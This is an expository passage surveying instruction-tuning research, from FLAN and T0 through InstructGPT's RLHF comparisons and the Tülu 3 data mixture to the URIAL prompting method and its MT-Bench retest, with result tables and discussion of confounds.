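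T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over all the templates for each dataset, while GPT-3's developers had reported the score for one prompt per dataset. To see how much the wording mattered, Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-3 for one natural language inference dataset. The prompt that GPT-3's developers had used scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, which is close to chance. Tuning evidently helps partly because users no longer have to find the right wording.

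Instruction tuning helped little on tasks where an instruction adds nothing. For example, a base model is already trained to do what's needed to choose the most likely ending to an unfinished sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks of this kind. On HellaSwag, a dataset of such tasks, T0 scored 34% with instructions and 58% without them.

### What the gain depends on

Fine-tuning on more kinds of task improves a model's scores on tasks it wasn't trained on. Wei and colleagues held out three groups of tasks and trained on the others, going from one group to seven. The average score on the held-out groups rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Wang and colleagues found that held-out scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, up to all 757. Going beyond 64 examples per task hardly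 helped. A model of 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks did about as well as one of 3 billion trained on 128.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, increased the number of training tasks to about 1,800, using T5 models of five sizes. Scores on held-out tasks kept rising up to the full 1,800 for all but the smallest model. Scores on tasks in the training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined slightly, though less so for larger models.

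Training on more tasks does not always produce a better model. Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on several collections and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, without worked examples. The model scored 41.4 after training on the 62 datasets of the original FLAN, but only 35.6 after training on the roughly 1,600 tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. With the enlarged Flan collection it scored 50.3, which fell to 41.7 without the inverted tasks, in which input and output are swapped, and to 45.4 without careful weighting of the sources. Removing the inverted tasks made almost no difference on tasks the model had trained on. Apparently, they keep the model from always treating the same kind of input in the same way.

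The two original teams disagreed about whether more templates per dataset help. Wei and colleagues saw a negligible effect. Sanh and colleagues found that a single template gave much of the gain, but that going from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets. They suspect the results differed because their volunteers wrote more varied templates. Longpre and colleagues found that if as little as 5% of the training data included worked examples in the prompt, the model did better even on prompts without them.

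These gains could in principle come from training on many tasks rather than from the instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs" and its French translation, and another on inputs preceded only by the name of the dataset. Both did substantially worse on held-out tasks than the model trained with natural-language instructions. The first model was at a disadvantage because its training included no instructions and the test did, but the second did worse even when it was tested with dataset names.

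Tuning improved the performance of FLAN models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse than their base models. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, while the larger models had enough left over to learn how to follow instructions in general.

Later results cast doubt on that explanation. T0's recipe improved a 3-billion-parameter model within weeks of FLAN's publication. Sanh and colleagues point to their more varied templates and to T5's different design and pre-training as possible reasons. Longpre and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter T5 model could benefit from about 1,800 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 40 tasks use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. More recently, *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying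 the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model kept improving as its tuning data grew from 10,000 to 50,000 instructions. The paper measured win rate on AlpacaEval 2, whereas FLAN was tested on held-out task groups, but the result still makes a general size threshold seem unlikely.

### One dataset or many

Training on a task's own data still improves accuracy on that task. Wang and colleagues trained a T5 model on 1,000 examples from each of their 119 English test tasks, and it scored 74.3, compared with 62.0 for Tk-Instruct, which had not been trained on those tasks. A developer who needs only one task and has plenty of labelled examples gives up some accuracy by relying on a general model.

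Instruction tuning can be combined with task-specific fine-tuning or prompting. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned plain T5 and Flan-T5, the version already trained on the Flan collection, on single datasets. Flan-T5 became at least as accurate as T5 in fewer training steps. On some tasks with little data, it beat the fine-tuned T5 without any further training. Instruction tuning also made the model easier to prompt. Wei and colleagues trained a soft prompt of ten vectors for each of several tasks, and it worked better with FLAN than with the base model, often by more than ten points when there were only 32 training examples. Adding worked examples to the prompt also improved FLAN on every group of tasks.

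It is less clear how much a model loses on other tasks when it is trained on just one, because Longpre and colleagues tested their single-task models only on the tasks they were trained on. The closest evidence is FLAN's ablation, in which training on one group of tasks led to worse performance on held-out tasks than training on several groups. However, later experiments found that some models trained on a single task can still follow other kinds of instructions.

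### Do models learn the instructions or the answer format?

Kung and Peng (2023) argue in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* that much of the gain in held-out scores comes from models learning to reply with one of the allowed answers and then stop, rather than from understanding new instructions. They retrained the 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct with task definitions cut down to the list of possible labels for classification tasks and removed altogether for tasks that involve writing text. These models did almost as well as models trained on the full definitions. Training on worked examples with wrong answers also made little difference as long as there were no more than 50 training items per task.

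They also calculated that a program that knew the allowed labels and picked one at random would be right 42.6% of the time. The untuned model was right 12.8% of the time, mostly because it rarely produced a valid label. After tuning on one example per task, it gave a valid label in 97% of cases and was right 43% of the time. Random guessing among the allowed labels would achieve nearly all of that improvement. With 200 examples per task the score reached 52%, so guessing doesn't account for some of the later gain.

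This is a serious objection to scores like Tk-Instruct's, where the model has to write out its answer, but it has less force against FLAN and T0. As Wang and colleagues point out, both teams scored classification tasks by comparing the probabilities the model gave each allowed answer, so a base model could not lose marks for replying in the wrong form. T0 still improved on its base model. Kung and Peng themselves found that T0 scored 34% on their classification tasks when it wrote freely, which is worse than guessing. It scored 51% once they restricted it to valid labels, so part of its low score came from wording its answers wrongly.

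Damaging the definitions may also have lowered scores so little because the two worked examples stayed in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested these parts separately on a model of 3 billion parameters. When the model was trained and tested with two examples alone, it scored 49.3, and adding a definition raised this by 5 points to 54.3. Without examples, it scored 21.2 with a short task name and 45.0 with a definition, a gain of about 24 points. Kung and Peng kept the examples, so their experiment corresponds to the case with the smaller gain. Some of the 24 points must still come from format, since a definition usually lists the possible labels.

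The kind of training data seems to matter too. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Without the full definitions, its score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. When they trained Alpaca's base model on Wang and colleagues' tasks instead, simplified definitions lowered the score by only about 3 points. A model can do well without relying much on the definition when every task comes with examples and a predictable type of answer, but varied requests make that harder. The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters, and Kung and Peng acknowledge that a base model may already understand instructions to some degree, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest.

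### What an open mixture contains now

The early mixtures consist largely of academic tests with short answers, and Ouyang and colleagues found them a poor match for what people actually asked GPT-3 to do. Current open mixtures look quite different. The most fully documented is the one that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, put together at the Allen Institute for AI. Its instruction-tuning stage uses 939,344 prompts:

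| Category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% |
| General conversation | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% |
| Languages other than English, mainly | 100,000 | 11% |
| Checkable constraints, such as a number of paragraphs | 29,980 | 3% |

The newer mixture takes 89,982 of its knowledge prompts from the Flan collection, just under a tenth of all its prompts. The Flan collection has 15 million examples, so the newer mixture is much smaller as well as more varied. Another 100,000 prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots, and language models wrote much of the rest. To vary the mathematics problems, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write them from the point of view of different invented people, drawn from a list of about 250,000.

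Lambert and colleagues designed their training mixture around skills rather than tasks. They first decided what the model should be good at, trained specialist models in mathematics to see how high a score was possible, and then adjusted the mixture until the general model came close. Earlier work held out whole kinds of task, but they set aside a second group of benchmarks and didn't look at the scores while developing the model. These benchmarks test mathematics, coding and other skills that the training data cover at length, so they can reveal overfitting to a particular test but are weak evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar kind of request. The constraint prompts in the training data also use the same 25 constraint types as IFEval, which makes the overfitting that Pyatkin and colleagues described more likely.

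Developers now also continue training after instruction tuning. Tülu 3 adds preference training and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4% to 33.5% and its IFEval score from 72.8 to 81.1. Its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies the Tülu 3 recipe to models whose pre-training data are also public, so outsiders can check what a base model had seen before tuning. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), uses separate data mixtures for a model that reasons at length before answering and one that replies directly, and takes each through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In one experiment, it also applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

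## Prompts, task mixtures and human feedback on real user requests: InstructGPT

The FLAN and T0 teams tested their models on academic tasks that a program could score. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI instead used requests that customers had typed into the company's models. They compared the effects on GPT-3 of a fixed prompt, two task mixtures, human demonstrations and RLHF, and called the RLHF model InstructGPT.

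### Rival methods on the same requests

About 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model and judged the finished models. The test requests came from customers with no requests in the training data. The table gives the results for models with 175 billion parameters.

| Model | What the researchers added to GPT-3 | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT to it |
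|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | Nothing | 85% (± 3) |
| Prompted GPT-3 | One fixed prefix with worked examples, before every request | 71% (± 4) |
| FLAN model | Fine-tuning on about a million examples from FLAN's datasets | 78% (± 4) |
| T0 model | Fine-tuning on about a million examples from T0's datasets | 79% (± 4) |
| Demonstration-tuned model | Fine-tuning on 12,725 requests with answers written by labelers | 73.4% (± 2) |

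InstructGPT was trained first on the demonstrations and then with RLHF. The reward model learned from rankings of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000 requests.

Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a small contest to find the prefix. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two prefixes, and the team kept the one whose answers scored highest with the reward model. The team also used the reward model to choose which saved version of each fine-tuned baseline to test, so the prompted and fine-tuned baselines all had some help in matching the labelers' preferences.

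The demonstration-tuned model served as a common opponent. Against it, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%.

### What an hour of prompt-writing was worth

Labelers also rated answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3, about the same as GPT-3 with its prefix, and lower than the demonstration-tuned model. Fine-tuning on nearly a million academic examples therefore raised ratings about as much as a prefix that one person wrote in an hour, while fine-tuning on some 13,000 demonstrations raised them more. A researcher who compared the prompt only with the task mixtures would have concluded that fine-tuning is no better than prompting on requests like these.

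The head-to-head results slightly favor the prompted model over the FLAN and T0 models, since InstructGPT beat it less often than it beat them. But this is weak evidence, because the same reasoning implies that the prompted model is about as good as the demonstration-tuned one, and labelers who compared those two found the prompted model worse.

Training on the demonstrations took only about 0.1% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3, and training InstructGPT took under 2%. A 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT still beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given its prefix.

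### Why the task mixtures fell short

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons, and the first is the mix of tasks. Among customers' requests, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and 11.2% asked for ideas. Classification made up 3.5%, and questions to answer from material in the request made up 2.6%. Public datasets lean heavily towards classification and question answering because a program can mark the answers. Even with general-knowledge questions included, classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

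The second reason is that inputs in public datasets vary too little. For example, a dataset may contain thousands of film reviews but no requests to write a cover letter.

Labelers invented 11,295 of the 12,725 requests used for the demonstrations, and customers supplied the other 1,430. Many of the invented requests repeated another's instruction with different worked examples. OpenAI needed invented requests to get started because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Labelers based some of them on the uses that applicants had described when they joined the waiting list, so it may be enough for the people who write the data to have users in mind.

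Answer length probably doesn't explain the gap between the demonstrations and the task mixtures. When labelers answered requests they had made up themselves, their answers averaged 38 tokens, hardly more than a typical answer in an academic dataset.

### Home advantage

OpenAI supplied nearly everything in this comparison. Customers had typed both the training and test requests into early versions of InstructGPT through the same interface, so they were probably requests that such a model handled well. These customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. The labelers who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, and they worked from OpenAI's instructions.

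The ranking of the models stayed much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. The researchers also split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, holding out a different group each time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the held-out group. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the tastes of particular labelers. But the new labelers came from the same hiring firms as the original ones, and neither group had written the requests, so these results don't establish whether the customers would have agreed.

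The prompted baseline is another weak point. The 71% measures InstructGPT's lead over the best of only four prefixes, and GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, too few for Anthropic's 4,600-word prompt. A better prompt might well have narrowed the lead.

Experiments outside OpenAI support the finding about task mixtures more strongly than the exact margins. *Self-Instruct* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from T0's data, and separately on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection used to train Tk-Instruct. The researchers wrote 252 instructions like those a user might send, on topics such as email, social media and programming, and graded the answers themselves. Both models did better than plain GPT-3 but clearly worse than an early InstructGPT.

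The same experiment included a third training set of about 52,000 instructions that GPT-3 had generated, starting from 175 examples written by people. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 of the generated examples, only 54% were fully valid. Yet GPT-3 trained on this set easily beat the models trained on academic data, and came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT in its share of acceptable answers. This fits the explanation based on variety, since the generated instructions were much more diverse than the academic ones and no more accurate. However, the researchers were evaluating their own method on a test they had written.

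The order reverses on academic tasks. Wang and colleagues found that Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT on their held-out tasks, and crowdworkers' judgements largely agreed with the automatic scores. In *Self-Instruct*, which measured overlap with the reference answers on these tasks, GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5 and InstructGPT scored 40.8. Each kind of training did best on requests that resembled its own data, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

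*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) used a different base model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, and trained it separately on each of twelve datasets. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 805 open-ended instructions with those of text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model.

| Training data | Average answer in the data, in tokens | Win rate on open-ended instructions | Score on MMLU |
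|---|---|---|---|
| Flan collection (sample) | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 39 | 4.2% | 49.7 |
| Open Assistant, conversations written by volunteers | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3 |
| ShareGPT, conversations that chatbot users chose to share | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3 |

The gap in win rate is very large, but the judge inflated it. Win rates closely tracked the number of distinct tokens in a model's answers, and a model trained on answers of 31 tokens writes short ones. The Flan data gave the best score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so the training had clearly taught the model something that the open-ended test did not measure. A mixture of academic data, human-written conversations and chatbot answers did best on average across all the tests, though ShareGPT alone had a higher win rate than the mixture.

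### Whether public datasets have caught up

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Illinois and Microsoft, reports a larger count of what people ask for. The team had GPT-4 label the task in 94,145 pieces of ShareGPT conversation and compared these tasks with those in 2,911 public English datasets. Question answering and text classification made up over two thirds of the datasets, while nearly all the users wanted free-form text. Help with writing accounted for 21.3% of the conversations and help with code for 19.9%. Some users, though fewer, asked for advice, a plan or a design, which academic datasets seldom cover. One, for example, wanted a driving route from London to Nice with charging stops for an electric car. People who publish their conversations may not be typical, but the mismatch is far too large for that to explain.

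Training data have since moved closer to real use, as the chatbot conversations in the Tülu 3 mixture show. Benchmarks have been slower to change. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, whereas users mostly want knowledge they can apply. In programming, *RealSWE* (2026) finds that 88% of real requests to coding agents give only the barest description of the problem, compared with 7% of the problems in two widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Real users also write much more casually. Developers choose training data partly by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks, so a mismatch between benchmarks and real use can also affect training.

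### French, code and bad instructions

Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it concerned code, but the model still followed some instructions in other languages and some about code. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, also in French, and InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly.

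This suggests that the model had learned something general about treating text as an instruction. However, Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure this, and they picked these requests to illustrate the point. InstructGPT often answered in English when the request was in another language. GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting, and even without it, GPT-3 answered the question about the program roughly half the time.

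Some failures were just as general. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and suggested several reasons. The researchers attributed this to a lack of training requests with false premises. The model also had trouble following several constraints at once and writing a summary in a set number of sentences, as the tenant's request required.

InstructGPT followed harmful instructions too. In one test, an automatic detector scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of 5,000 sentence openings. GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored almost the same without an instruction, at 0.231 and 0.234. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3, at 0.196 against 0.233. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it scored higher, at 0.400 against 0.285. Fine-tuning had strengthened the effect of instructions in both directions but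 barely changed the model's toxicity when it had none.

### What RLHF cost on public tests

RLHF on customers' requests made the model worse at several academic tasks. These are scores for the largest models with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need reasoning over a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
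| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy, which the standard InstructGPT includes. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict samples of GPT-3's original pre-training text. The combined training maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log (p_θ(y | x) / p_d(y | x))] + γ E[log p_θ(z)].

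The first term, an average over requests x and the model's answers y, is the usual goal of RLHF, the reward r minus the drift penalty with weight β. p_d is the model trained on demonstrations. The second term, an average over pre-training texts z, is the ordinary goal of pre-training, with weight γ. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. Labelers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without the second term.

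Strengthening the penalty instead didn't undo the losses in tests on the smallest model, even with β raised a hundredfold and the penalty measuring distance from GPT-3 itself. It also sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' requests, so it doesn't directly preserve how the model handles other kinds of text, which the pre-training samples cover.

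Even with this remedy, InstructGPT scored only 15.2 on DROP without worked examples, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. The model trained only on demonstrations had already dropped to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause. With examples in the prompt, the demonstration-only model scored 35.9, slightly higher than GPT-3 with examples. It could still do the task, but it now needed examples in the prompt.

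In later work, these losses look smaller and less consistent. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reproduced them on a 3-billion-parameter model and found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between alignment and retained abilities. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, correcting for lucky guesses. They did not rely on average scores because these can stay the same when a model forgets one fact and learns another. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and factual knowledge, and improved mathematics. Larger models forgot less. Merging models' weights did not reliably reduce forgetting.

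It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning causes more forgetting than other kinds of fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that it causes less than supervised fine-tuning, and attributes this to training on the model's own outputs. The 2022 SQuAD scores suggest the opposite. With worked examples, the demonstration-tuned model scored 65.9, while the model trained with RLHF alone scored 52.0.

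Developers still mix in older data to protect existing abilities. In *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, developers reused part of the original post-training data and added new examples generated by the unmodified model. But when *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data with and without general data, the general data reduced forgetting of some abilities and increased forgetting of others, particularly those related to the models' behavior and adherence to required formats.

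## Three examples in place of fine-tuning: URIAL and its retest

Ouyang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a prefix that someone wrote in an hour. By late 2023 anyone could download a better base model, and Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, made a much stronger case for prompting in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared tuned models with their base models token by token and concluded that tuning mostly changes style, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis. They then wrote a prompt of about a thousand tokens to supply the style, and called the method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment".

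### Where a tuned model departs from its base model

The comparison starts with an answer from the tuned model. Lin and colleagues gave it a request q and generated the answer o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. They then went through the answer one position at a time. At position t, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer so far, o₁ to oₜ₋₁, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by the probability that the base model assigned to it. The base rank η is the place of the tuned model's choice, oₜ, in this ranking. It sorts the positions into three kinds:

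- Unshifted (η = 1): both models have the same favourite.
- Marginal (η = 2 or 3): the base model prefers another token but could easily produce this one.
- Shifted (η > 3): the base model would be unlikely to produce this token.

Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens written by Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Shifted tokens were about as rare in two other pairs of models, where the tuned model had received instruction tuning but not RLHF.

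The shifted tokens mostly reflected an assistant's style. They included "Hello", "Thank", "Here" before a list, "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the start of "Remember", which introduces a closing piece of advice. Words that carry knowledge were mostly unshifted. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the base model had the tokens for "Chihuahua" and the details of its size among its most likely choices. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", it could write a good answer by itself. Shifts were also concentrated early in the response. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

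This is good evidence that the base model has the knowledge, but weaker evidence that it would use it. At every position, the base model is given the tuned model's preceding text, so its own choices never affect what it predicts next. If it generated the text itself, it would diverge from the tuned model at the first token where their top choices differ. Their top choices differ at 22.3% of tokens, so this would happen within about five tokens on average, and probably sooner, because the differences cluster at the start.

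Counting tokens also gives them all equal weight. An answer of 200 tokens would have about 16 shifted ones, and if one is the "cannot" in "I cannot help with that", it determines the rest of the answer. Some of the agreement must also come from grammar, since any competent model can predict the second half of a common phrase. A small share of shifted tokens can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour. Lin and colleagues also tested directly whether a prompt can produce the same change.

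### A prompt in ChatGPT's style

The URIAL prompt is 671 words long, about a seventh the length of Anthropic's 2021 prompt. It opens with rules adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt. These require the assistant to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to give detailed, well-structured and engaging answers that contain nothing harmful or illegal. They also allow it to decline to discuss controversial topics.

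Three example requests follow, each with an answer, under headings that label the requests and answers. One asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a refusal. Another asks the model to play a detective and explain how to get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The third asks for common types of renewable energy. None of Anthropic's fourteen conversations included a refusal.

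Lin and colleagues put most of their effort into the style of the answers. They had noticed that people often disliked a base model's answers even when the facts were right, and that ChatGPT's were better organised and more polite. A plain answer to the energy question would name solar, wind and a few others in one line. The restyled answer opens with a greeting, explains five types in a numbered list, and ends with a summary and an invitation to ask more. The greetings, list numbers and closing remarks are much the same tokens that had shifted in the comparison of models.

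### Close to tuned models on the first test

The team tested URIAL on 1,000 requests. Most of the 800 ordinary requests came from AlpacaEval and from LIMA, a small instruction-tuning project. The other 200 were attempts to get harmful answers. GPT-4 rated answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated answers to the harmful requests for safety on the same scale.

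| Base model | What steered it | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | A template around the request | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | Three plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | Three examples retrieved for each request | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning, including RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
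| Mistral-7B | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction tuning | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | A template around the request | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B | Fine-tuning, including RLHF | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

URIAL did slightly better than the developers' own tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. Lin and colleagues infer that when the base model is strong, tuning may matter less than people had believed. The larger model's answers were shorter with URIAL, averaging 171 words compared with 258 after tuning, so length doesn't explain its result. The choice of examples hardly mattered, since another set of three gave Mistral-7B an average score of 4.64.

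A program picked the retrieved examples from 800,000 pairs for their similarity to the user's request. URIAL's fixed examples scored 0.61 higher on average, which Lin and colleagues take to mean that an example's style matters more than its relevance. But more than half of that margin comes from the safety rating, where URIAL's prompt had both a rule against harmful answers and a sample refusal for the model to copy. The difference in helpfulness was only 0.24.

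The safety ratings also suggest that the examples don't need to include a refusal. With the rules and only the renewable energy example, Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety, up from 1.50. Anthropic's prompt had a similar effect, although URIAL's rules mention harm explicitly. Anthropic's prompt had failed against determined attackers who could adapt over several turns, but none of these requests came from such an attacker.

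Scores were near the top of the test's scale. GPT-4 averaged 4.80, and a prompted Llama-2-70B differed from it by 0.06 points. Human judges also called most pairs of answers ties. Shown 100 pairs, they preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and its tuned version in 8.9%. For Llama-2-70B, they called 75.1% ties. These results support the claim that URIAL produced acceptable answers to these requests, but a harder test might still reveal differences between the models. Lin and colleagues found open models, with or without URIAL, weaker than OpenAI's at coding, mathematics and science, and they don't recommend replacing fine-tuning for such work.

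### The retest on MT-Bench

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), at EPFL in Switzerland, ran a harder test of URIAL in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They compared base models using URIAL with the official tuned versions on MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of the requests in the original test. They also had access to the base model of GPT-4, which OpenAI has never released to the public. Each cell below gives the score with URIAL, then the tuned model's score.

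| Base model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
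| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

Most of the URIAL scores come from the method's own code repository, so a careless reimplementation can't explain them. As in 2023, URIAL nearly matches fine-tuning on Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, two of the models on which Lin and colleagues originally tested the prompt, and it scores higher on first turns. On every other model, it scores lower on both turns.

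These results count against the idea that a stronger base model needs less tuning. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's average rose from 7.20 to 8.74, while the average with URIAL fell from 7.11 to 6.40. The first-turn score with URIAL barely changed. Part of the explanation is that developers got much better at tuning, so tuned models were harder to match in 2024 than in 2023. GPT-4's own margin may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4 was also the judge.

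Scores by subject show that tuning can change more than style. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.25 in mathematics with URIAL and 6.50 after tuning, compared with 9.00 and 9.80 in the humanities. The doubled mathematics score is hard to explain by style alone. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, however, the mathematics scores were 3.35 and 3.40, so the gain seems to depend on what the developer put into the training. For GPT-4, the gap between URIAL and tuning was less than a point in mathematics but four points in the humanities. Each subject had few conversations, so small differences are unreliable.

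### What the prompt contributes

Zhao and colleagues took the method apart to find out what made it work, and the first thing they found lay outside the prompt. A language model gives each possible next token v a score z_v. The program that generates the text turns these scores into probabilities,

P(v) ∝ exp(z_v / T),

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities, which now and then produces a very unlikely token. As T approaches 0, it always takes the top token. URIAL's code sets the temperature to 0 and adds a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text and keeps a base model from going round in circles. MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by subject and has no such penalty.

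With URIAL's decoding settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without the prompt and 7.00 with it. Changing the settings affected the unprompted base model a lot, the prompted one less and the tuned model hardly at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning reshapes the token probabilities so that even fairly random sampling gives good text. Always choosing the most likely token gives a base model some of that benefit without tuning.

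But sampling settings can't explain everything. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, and Llama-2-70B's helpfulness score still rose from 3.70 with a bare template to 4.72 with URIAL. The retest also found a gain on AlpacaEval 2, which compared the model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. Mistral-7B-v0.2's length-corrected win rate was low but nearly tripled, from 2.9% without examples to 8.2% with URIAL. The prompt's apparent benefit depends heavily on whether a judge scores single answers or compares them with a strong model's.

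To separate the effect of the rules from that of the examples, Zhao and colleagues tried every subset of the three examples, each with and without the rules. The rules made no clear difference to the score on either turn, whereas each additional example tended to raise the first-turn score. This result isn't evidence about safety, because MT-Bench doesn't test refusals. The version of URIAL printed with the retest also has no rule about harm, and its examples are about renewable energy, a sum involving hair clips and how to deep-fry a turkey.

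They then damaged the examples in various ways to see what the model was picking up from them. These are first-turn scores:

| What the three examples contained | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each question with the next one's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Each question with an answer from the same subject | 6.24 | 6.26 |
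| Each question with an answer from another subject | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Each question with its own answer | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone help nearly as much as complete examples, which suggests that the model mainly learns from them what an answer looks like. Pairing questions with the wrong answers is worse than giving no examples, unless the answer is on the same subject as the question, in which case the score stays close to that with no examples. Presumably, mismatched pairs show the model that an answer need not address its question. With six examples instead of three, shifting each answer to the next question lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.13, where the minimum is 1.

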